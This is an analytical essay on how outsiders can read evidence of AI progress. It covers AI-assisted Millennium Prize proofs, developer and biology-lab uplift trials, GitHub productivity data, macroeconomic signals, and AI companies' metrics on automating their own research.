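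The two problems are among seven for which the Clay Institute has offered prizes since 2000. Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) sets out a slow procedure:

1. The solution has to appear in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute. The institute can relax some of the conditions if experts advise it that a published solution is likely to be correct.
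2. Mathematicians examine the solution for at least two years after that.
3. The institute decides whether mathematicians around the world generally accept it.
4. If the institute thinks the solution merits detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including at least two experts in the area.
5. The institute decides whether to award the prize and who should share it. It pays special attention to whether the solution depends crucially on insights that other people published earlier.

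The two years start with publication, not with the announcement. If a suitable journal published the Riemann proof in January 2027, the prize could be awarded in January 2029 at the earliest. It could easily take longer, because Alpöge still has to understand the argument well enough to write it up properly. The Clay Mathematics Institute's president said that the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided whether to give Alpöge the prize. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, the institute described the proof as formally verified but said that the unhurried evaluation remained valuable. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize for its own result.

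An award would be strong evidence that a proof is correct and that the right people got the credit, but an outsider would learn little new about AI from it. If someone is already 98% sure the Riemann proof is correct, the prize can raise their confidence by at most two percentage points. Anyone who counts the proof in 2026 and the prize some years later as two signs of progress is counting the same evidence twice.

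The rules also complicate forecasts. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel, LEAP, how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially assist in solving one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the 277 experts' median answers as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. But a quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less.

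Experts with high forecasts often cited a statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems. They also cited AI's gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad. Those with low forecasts pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Many added that the two-year wait made 2027 and 2030 almost impossible, however good AI became. The one prize awarded so far came more than seven years after publication.

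Some of these experts were therefore forecasting what AI could do, and others when a committee would finish its work. Within 15 months of the survey, AI had helped produce Lean proofs for two of the problems, but neither had won a prize.

### How many attempts failed

Companies announce their successes, but a success is hard to interpret without knowing how many other attempts failed. OpenAI tried all six open Millennium problems in September and announced a solution to one. Epoch built FrontierMath Erdős to count failures systematically.

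The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and some stayed open mainly because few people had tried them. Thomas Bloom, who catalogs the problems, chose 68 from 652 open ones that he thought were both important and difficult (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). Epoch let each of five AI models try every problem once, spending at most $300 and 72 hours. A model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the other four solved none.

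Epoch then tried again with Astra, often with larger budgets, which brought the number of problems solved to 5. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but Epoch spent more than $220,000 on all its attempts, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. A company that reported only the cost of its successful attempts could make its AI look dozens or hundreds of times cheaper than it was.

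The scores were low partly because of the test's conditions. An AI system might find a proof but run out of money while translating it into Lean. AI systems did much better with fewer restrictions. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes proof. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in that release.

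I think the 17 are more informative than the 722. Bloom fixed his list before OpenAI published anything, so the company could not choose which problems were on it, and everyone can see the 51 that remain unsolved. But the 2 is one model's score on a small budget, while the 17 includes solutions by anyone, using any method and any amount of money, so the rise from 2 to 17 doesn't measure how much AI improved in two months.

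### What people contributed

OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents to find its Navier–Stokes proof, which took them 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. OpenAI's staff chose the problems and gave different versions to different groups of agents. When some agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, the staff moved others to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The staff also passed useful ideas between groups.

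Alpöge chose to approach the Riemann hypothesis by adapting a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* quotes him as saying that near the end Claude "far outpaced me". Both cases are strong evidence that AI can do extraordinary mathematics under expert direction, but weaker evidence that it could run a research program alone, which some forecasts of transformative AI require.

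It can also be hard to tell whose ideas an AI system used. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked for nearly a year on problems close to OpenAI's, using Claude and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI started its effort after hearing a rumor that turned out to be about the pair's work. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on their Codex sessions, which contained drafts, and said he got no answer about training. He said he was not making an accusation.

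OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, and that the proofs differ significantly. But the company concedes that its models may have benefited from records of the pair's work with its tools, stripped of identifying details. Checking the proof in Lean can't settle this, because a proof is equally valid whoever had the idea. But if the model learned from the pair's drafts, its proof is weaker evidence that AI can find such ideas on its own.

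In a similar dispute in biology, Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. The *New York Times* article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that a Copenhagen group had studied the system for four years and said it had shared its findings with Claude. The discovery could be genuine even if Claude's part in it was small.

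Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution. No AI company selected these papers, though some of the increase may come from authors becoming more willing to admit using AI.

### Questions to ask about a claimed discovery

- Who chose the problem, and did they choose it before or after the AI solved it? How hard had specialists tried to solve it before?
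- How many other problems did the company try, and how many attempts failed on this one?
- What did people contribute, including any unpublished work that the AI might have learned from? Could someone without their expertise have got the same result?
- Who outside the company checked it, and what exactly did they check? For a Lean proof, who confirmed that the statement matches the original problem?

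## Trials, workplaces and economic statistics

A verified discovery shows what AI can do at its best, usually with experts directing it. Forecasts of economic transformation also depend on how much AI helps with ordinary work. Researchers call this gain in speed or output "uplift". The most direct way to measure it is a randomized trial, in which chance decides who gets to use AI. If the two groups perform very differently, the cause is probably the AI rather than the kind of person who chooses to use it.

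### Programmers who thought they were faster

METR ran a trial of this kind in early 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The 16 experienced programmers who took part had worked on their public software projects for five years on average, and each listed real bugs to fix and features to add. For each task, they estimated how long it would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. They completed 246 tasks and reported their own working times.

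Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20%. On a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they would have spent 119 minutes with it but thought they had spent 80. Among outside experts, economists predicted a 39% cut in working time and machine learning specialists a 38% cut.

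Screen recordings explain some of the slowdown. With AI, the programmers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The projects were also hard for AI to help with. They averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards, and the programmers already knew things about them that nobody had written down. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might well speed up work on new projects or unfamiliar code, and that later models might speed up even this group.

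The mistaken belief matters more to an outsider than the slowdown, which applied to tools that soon went out of date. If skilled people can be wrong about whether AI makes them faster or slower, even sincere testimonials are weak evidence.

### Why the second trial was harder to run

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that AI now appeared to save time:

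| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the newer results are consistent with AI having made no difference. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most from AI were missing from the data. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

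One programmer admitted avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Leaving out even a few such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that take 2 hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without it and 2 hours with it. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20. If the programmer submits only the first nine, the experiment shows no gain.

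Some programmers also couldn't easily say how long a task had taken them, because they did something else while an AI agent worked on it. METR concluded that its data were only very weak evidence about the size of the gain.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to allow for the missing people and tasks. The overall gain in the data was about 6%. Giving more weight to the kinds of tasks and programmers that seemed to benefit most raised it to about 20%. The analyst deliberately chose assumptions that favored a high figure and did not offer the 20% as a best guess.

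The refusals are some evidence that AI had become very useful, since people were giving up paid work to avoid going without it. They aren't proof, because the programmers in the first trial also liked using AI even though it was slowing them down. In May, METR (2026) turned to a survey that asked separately about gains in speed and gains in the value of the work, while acknowledging that people have trouble answering such questions accurately. The distinction is useful because a task that AI makes ten times faster may be one that nobody would have bothered to do without it.

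### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could help novices acquire skills that might be dangerous. The trial gave 153 participants eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Nobody received a protocol or help from a scientist.

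Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could not measure the effect precisely. The results are compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three-quarters.

The partial results look better for AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, the first of the core tasks, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and 21 of them were reached by a larger share of the AI group than of the others. After seeing the data, they combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.62.

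AI helped much more when the work was done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. In the laboratory, people also had to handle equipment, keep samples clean and order the right materials, and the models often gave them incorrect DNA sequences. The laboratory groups with and without AI both rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Unlike METR's programmers, the novices with AI became less convinced over the eight weeks that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

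The trial used models from June to August 2025. It is good evidence that models with high scores on biology tests did not make novices competent in a laboratory, but it can't establish what novices could do with the models of late 2026. Trials generally have this weakness because recruiting people, training them and analyzing the results takes many months, and by then developers have replaced the models tested.

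### A company that set out to double its output

Workplace records cover far more people over a longer time than trials do, but nobody randomly assigns who uses AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their productivity within a year. The company measured productivity by pull requests, bundles of code changes that programmers submit for colleagues to check and add to the product. It paid for AI tools without limiting their use, so it was an unusually favorable setting for AI.

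By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2. AI may not have caused all of this increase. To separate its effect, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose use had stayed the same. Their main estimate was that AI had multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when someone began using AI and kept rising with use.

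Even the 1.46 figure depends on assumptions. Developers who were becoming more productive anyway might have used AI more, which would make it look more effective than it was. Two other statistical methods, which compared new users only with people who had not yet started, gave average gains of 14% and 18%, though the 18% gain could have been due to chance. But those methods treat the company's rapid rise in early 2026 as a general trend, so they probably underestimate AI's effect.

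A target also encourages people to inflate the number. Developers could have inflated it by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra days of work explain at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues take this as evidence against gaming, though they could not measure how much the extra code was worth.

AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, where the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. The projects in METR's first trial were ten years old on average, so the slowdown in that trial may conflict less with these gains than it seems to.

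Checking the code became the new problem, as the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Humans reviewed 68% of them, down from 89%, while AI reviewed about 84%, up from about 19%. Human reviewers also increasingly approved code without comment. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which suggests that quality had not collapsed, but this measure misses many kinds of defect.

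Data from other companies are less reassuring. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes records that the software firm Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. Individual output rose, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster.

### More code, but not much more software

A pull request is only a step toward a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, to see how much of the gains reached finished software. They matched each AI user with a similar developer from a year earlier, because by 2026 many people who appeared not to use AI were probably using it privately.

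They estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone. In the table below, a commit is a set of related changes that a programmer saves together, and a release is a finished version of the software for people to use.

| What a developer produces | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
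| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Programming looks already transformed if you count lines of code, but only usefully improved if you count releases, and the gain for users looks smaller still. More new apps appeared in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, which could be where AI helps most.

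### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

A simple calculation shows how a huge gain on one part of a job can become a modest gain on the whole. Suppose a job takes 40 hours, and AI makes 90% of it ten times faster. Those 36 hours shrink to 3.6, but the other 4 hours stay the same. The job now takes 7.6 hours, so it is about 5.3 times faster, not ten. In general,

overall speed-up = 1 / (share unchanged + share made faster ÷ speed-up of that share)

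| Share of the job that AI speeds up | If that share is 10 times faster | If that share takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

The same formula fits the GitHub figures if producing commits had been about 36% of the work. Making that part 2.8 times faster, with nothing else changed, would raise releases to 1.3 times their previous level. That share is plausible, since people also have to decide what to build, review it, test it and prepare it for users.

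Demirer and colleagues measure the bottleneck with an "elasticity of substitution", which describes how easily one input can replace another. An elasticity above 1 means that more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, while below 1 even an unlimited amount of one brings only a limited gain if the other stays scarce. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, so extra code is a poor substitute for people's time.

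Skeptics can point to this as a reason to expect slow economic change, but we can't infer from it how long the bottleneck will last. The right-hand column of the table rises from 10 to 100 as AI takes over the next 9% of the job, and it has no limit once AI does everything. Output could therefore grow slowly for years while AI takes over most of a job, then very quickly when it takes over the rest. Someone who expects transformative AI in five years and someone who expects it in fifty could both have predicted a 30% rise in releases by 2026. They would disagree about how soon AI can do the remaining human steps, and whether new bottlenecks will appear, such as the limited time people have to try new apps.

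### Adoption and young workers' jobs

National statistics cover the whole economy but contain little detail about how people use AI. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use it. The share answering yes to the same question rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (*Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, 2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok (*AI and Employment*, 2026). If the share kept rising at that rate, six percentage points a year, half of American firms would be using AI in a little under five years.

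The percentage of firms using AI is weak evidence of progress toward transformative AI. A firm that uses a chatbot to draft letters counts the same as one that has handed most of its work to agents. Spreadsheets and email also spread to most businesses without transforming the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. The percentage could also understate AI's effect, because a few very large firms could change a whole industry while barely raising the percentage.

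Employment figures could also indicate progress, since AI that can replace workers should eventually affect hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but reported no widespread displacement of workers. AI may plausibly affect beginners first, because they often do the routine, well-described tasks it handles best and because a company can stop hiring them without dismissing anyone.

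People dispute how much of the gap AI caused. Many of the exposed jobs are in software and other office work, where employers had hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when borrowing became more expensive. Companies usually reduce entry-level hiring first in a slowdown. Researchers can allow for some of this by comparing workers within the same firm or industry, but they can't randomly assign AI to some occupations and not others.

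The gap also doesn't measure how many jobs were lost. If employment fell by 10% in the exposed group and rose by 11% among their peers, the exposed group would end up 19% behind, even though some of the young people might have moved from one kind of job to the other. Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would mainly be evidence that AI can do some junior work, and ordinary automation has already taken over some of the work in many occupations.

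### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus, an economist who won the Nobel Prize for his work on climate change, looked for signs that the whole economy was about to accelerate. He defined a singularity as a point at which computing makes growth speed up without limit, and for his calculations he set the threshold at growth of 20% a year.

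His model depends on the same elasticity that Demirer and colleagues estimated for software. If computers and software can easily replace labor (an elasticity above 1), the economy can use them to produce ever more computers and software, and growth accelerates. If they can't, the shortage of labor limits growth. In one simulation, he set the elasticity at 1.25 and let computing improve by 10% a year. Growth looked unremarkable for decades, then went "off the charts" after about 70 years. The GitHub estimate of 0.25 is below 1, though it describes one industry and could change as AI does more of the reviewing.

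Nordhaus derived six predictions from this model, and added a seventh test of whether consumers shift their spending toward goods whose prices are falling fast. The working-paper version of *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* reports these results for the United States:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share on goods with fast-falling prices | No. The shifts slowed growth very slightly |
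| Productivity growth speeds up | No. It averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, with no upturn |
| Owners of capital get a growing share of income | Yes. Their share rose by almost half a percentage point a year after 2000 |
| Capital goods get cheaper at a growing rate | No. The decline relative to wages slowed to 0.5% a year after 2000 |
| The capital stock grows much faster than output | No. It grew slightly more slowly |
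| Information technology makes up a growing share of capital | Yes, but from a low base. Software reached only 1.6% by 2012 |
| Wages grow faster | No. Growth slowed from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% |

Five tests were negative and two were positive, but even the positive ones suggested a distant date. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%. That share was around 40% in the data, and at its recent rate of increase it would reach 80% in about 2100. To reach 80% in 20 years, it would have to rise by two percentage points a year, more than four times as fast.

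Some technologists objected that the statistics miss the benefits of free services such as online maps. Nordhaus estimated the missing value of people's personal time online at about 0.7% of GDP in 2015. Counting it would raise annual growth by only 0.04 percentage points, far too little to amount to a boom.

The results are convincing for the period they cover, but the data end between 2012 and 2014, before modern language models. No later run of all seven tests has become a standard reference. The method also assumes that past trends will continue. Computers before 2014 couldn't do most of the work that people do, so their effects are weak evidence about machines that can. If AI became able to do that work, the elasticity would change, and an extrapolation from earlier decades would not have predicted the change.

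### What interest rates might reveal

Bond prices depend on what investors expect, so they could in principle give a much earlier warning. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from a standard formula in economics:

r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, and g is the yearly growth in consumption. Impatience, ρ (rho), is how much people prefer having something now to having it later. θ (theta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they become richer. If θ is 1, someone who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much.

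People who expect to be much richer in the future have little reason to save and would rather borrow, which lets lenders charge more. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%, while growth of 30% a year gives 31%. Economists disagree about θ, but even at 0.5, near the bottom of the usual range, growth of 30% would imply a rate of 16%.

The prospect of extinction would also raise interest rates, because people would have less reason to save for a future they might not see. In the formula, this appears as a higher ρ. Interest rates are a better signal than share prices because they would rise whether investors expected a boom or a catastrophe, while share prices might rise with a boom and fall with a catastrophe.

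Chow and colleagues tested the theory using data on government bonds whose payments rise with inflation and surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. When forecasters expected faster growth, real interest rates were usually higher. In an earlier online version of the argument, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or financial markets were badly wrong about it.

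The argument is weaker against someone who thinks transformative AI is merely possible. Suppose investors see a 50% chance that AI will have made everyone vastly richer in 30 years, and otherwise expect growth of 1% a year. A bond that makes a single payment in 30 years is worth almost nothing to them in the first case, because they won't need the money. So they will pay about half what they would if they were sure of slow growth. But halving the bond's price raises its yearly return only from 2% to about 4.4%.

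| Chance of vast wealth (or extinction) within 30 years | Real interest rate on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 4.4% |
| 90% | 10% |

A rate near 2% would therefore be strong evidence that investors don't consider transformative AI nearly certain, but it would hardly show whether they give it no chance or a 10% chance. Government borrowing or a change in central bank policy could easily move rates by 0.4 points. A rise to 10% would be much harder to explain in other ways.

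Interest rates might also stay low even if investors did expect rapid growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that "economic growth" can take different forms. The formula depends on whether growth makes an extra dollar less valuable, and Chow and colleagues acknowledge cases where it might not. If AI produces wonderful new things to buy, such as treatments that add years of healthy life, even very rich people may still want more money. They may also want more if they mostly care about being richer than their neighbors, since growth that lifts everyone equally would leave them as eager for money as before.

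Fear could also push interest rates down, because people who expect AI to enrich the country but take their own jobs have good reason to save. And if most investors haven't thought about transformative AI, the prices they set contain no information about it. Bond traders are mostly outsiders too, so low rates partly reflect what other outsiders believe.

### Which signals could come in time

Interest rates are the only one of these signals that could move decades before transformative AI arrives, and they would do so only if investors became convinced early that it was coming. Outsiders can look up the yields on inflation-linked bonds at any time. A rise of several percentage points in many countries at once, without a matching rise in government borrowing, would deserve attention. The absence of such a rise is weaker evidence, for the reasons above.

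Trials and workplace records could give months or years of warning. The most useful figure to follow is probably the gap between code written and software released. If releases began to catch up with commits, and people used the results, AI would be starting to remove the human bottleneck rather than just adding to the work waiting for people. It would be a similar sign if a company stopped having people review code and failures didn't increase. Neither is likely to happen much if AI still only helps with the easy parts of the job.

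AI adoption and young people's employment will probably change before transformative AI arrives, but they would change in much the same way if AI were an ordinary technology. Their likelihood ratios are therefore close to 1. A sharp fall in employment among experienced workers across many occupations would be much stronger evidence, though the transformation might already have begun by then.

Most of Nordhaus's signs would appear during the transformation or after it. Information technology's share of capital could rise early, because companies have to buy chips and build data centers before AI can use them, but firms also overbuild during booms that don't lead to a transformation. Productivity and wages would respond only once AI was doing a lot of work throughout the economy. By the time capital's share of income reached 80%, everyone would already have noticed the transformation.

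National statistics could be especially late to show progress if AI first takes over AI research. AI researchers are a tiny part of the workforce, so even a complete takeover of their work would barely affect figures for employment or business adoption, and the evidence would be inside a few companies.

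## What AI companies report about automating their own research

Many forecasts of fast progress depend on AI taking over AI research. Each better system would then speed up work on the next one, so progress could accelerate even if companies stopped hiring researchers and buying chips. This is usually called recursive self-improvement. Someone who expects it can forecast a few years of ordinary progress followed by a year of very fast progress, while someone who doesn't will mostly extend existing trends.

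Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, argues that public benchmarks measure what models can do but not how much they speed up AI development, so direct evidence has to come from inside AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published several internal figures, each measuring something different.

### Code written by AI

Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. This share is little evidence of how much faster the company produces code. The total could have grown fivefold if staff wrote as much as before, or stayed the same if Claude only wrote code that staff would otherwise have written.

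Anthropic also reported that in the second quarter of 2026, its contributors added eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before, applied several standard economic models, and estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He presents this as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

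His assumption about the lines matters a lot because, in the GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues, AI multiplied the number of lines of code by 17 but the number of finished releases by only 1.3.

Coding is also only part of research, so faster coding speeds up research by a smaller factor. If writing code took a quarter of a researcher's time and became eight times faster, the whole job would go only about 1.3 times as fast. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the bottleneck at Anthropic has already moved to the people who review what Claude writes.

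### Work that Claude "leads"

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which uses Epoch AI's scale from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works without humans. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the two levels that matter most at present. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

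Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at one of these two levels, and none was at AL5.

The rise is striking, but it could reflect a modest underlying change because the measure has a threshold. If many tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a small reduction in the supervision they needed would have moved them all to AL4. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. Even if the ratings are fair, "26% of the work" isn't the same as 26% of the hours people used to spend, since some of the tasks may be new.

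If the 26% did refer to hours, and Claude now did this work instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. For research to go twice as fast, people would also have to do the other 74% about one and a half times as fast.

### OpenAI's research intern

In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition gives no success rate and no limit on how much help the system may need, so an outsider can't tell whether the system clearly qualified or was a borderline case.

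OpenAI's supporting figures are more useful. By mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor, counting eight hours of an agent's running time as a day. This measures how much work staff hand to agents, and an agent that runs for eight hours and fails still adds a full workday. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the figure doesn't show how many researchers the agents could replace.

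OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. The company cautions that it had far more computing power by then, which would have raised the number anyway.

The success rates of OpenAI's agents were rising, but people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The 16-minute time horizon that Naam calculated for the agents is also consistent with success rates rising from a low base. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of what the agents produced. OpenAI's researchers were mostly having agents carry out research while deciding for themselves what to pursue.

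### Is research twice as fast?

The most informative question is how much AI speeds up research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled.

This is compatible with all the larger numbers above. It is harder to reconcile with a survey earlier in the year, in which Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude had made them about four times as productive. Part of the gap may be real, since a researcher who works four times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. But METR's first developer trial showed that skilled programmers can believe AI is speeding them up when it is slowing them down, so the survey probably deserves less weight than the company's overall judgment.

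### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked how much AI would have to help with AI research before progress could keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computing power. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. Even complete automation of AI research wouldn't guarantee it, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

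In their model, the acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

return to research × research gained from better AI × better AI gained from better algorithms > 1

The first quantity is how fast algorithms improve relative to how fast companies increase their research resources. Both have roughly tripled each year, so this ratio is about 1. The third is how much the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises each time the computing power used in training grows 2.7-fold, which is about 6.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power. For the three quantities to multiply to at least 1, the second, which is the gain in research productivity from each extra ECI point, must be at least 1 divided by 6.5, or about 15%.

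Nobody has properly measured how much research productivity grows with each point, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineering at all. If research productivity has quadrupled since then, as Anthropic's staff survey suggested, it has grown by about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but even that figure gives a result below the threshold.

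The same arithmetic works for other estimates. Any improvement in algorithms would produce better AI, which would lead to a further improvement. The last column shows the size of that further improvement as a fraction of the first.

| Research productivity compared with early 2025 | Gain per ECI point | Share of each improvement that comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4% | 28% |
| 4 times | 9% | 56% |
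| About 10 times | 15% | All of it |

In the middle row, a 10% improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of 5% to 6%, then one of about 3%, and the effect fades. Anthropic says its research is not yet twice as fast, which would put the company at or below the top row.

These are averages over 16 points, but the condition depends on the gain from the latest point. Suppose productivity rose by 20% over the first 12 points and then reached double its starting level over the last four. Each of those last four would have added about 14%, almost enough to meet the condition. So a company can truthfully report that its research is less than twice as fast and still be close to a self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

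Other considerations raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research resources are now growing twice as fast as algorithms improve, the return to research falls to one half, and each ECI point has to add about 30%. Computing power for experiments could also become the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 and final training runs used 10%.

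An acceleration could also be brief or narrow. If a piece of software already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI research can at most double that efficiency. AI might also become extremely good at improving whatever a program can score but advance slowly at everything else. AI research would then speed up with little effect on most of the economy.

### Two papers the agents couldn't write

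A crucial question is therefore whether AI can do the parts of research that no program can score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), using what they call shadow evaluations. They took the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. An AI agent worked on each question without access to the paper, so it couldn't look up the answer. The researchers behind each paper, who had spent months on the same problem, then graded the agent's work as they would any conference submission.

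Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate credits for experiments. The researchers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

The agents did all the engineering. They fixed broken machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. This surprised the project's collaborators, most of whom had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The agents' first ideas resembled the ones the human authors had started with.

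The two agents made poor decisions about what to do next. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both rejected promising ideas after small, weak experiments. They asked AI reviewers for criticism, and their own review tool never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, but they added caveats instead of starting again. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent.

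Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's software. That agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, but most of the other failures recurred.

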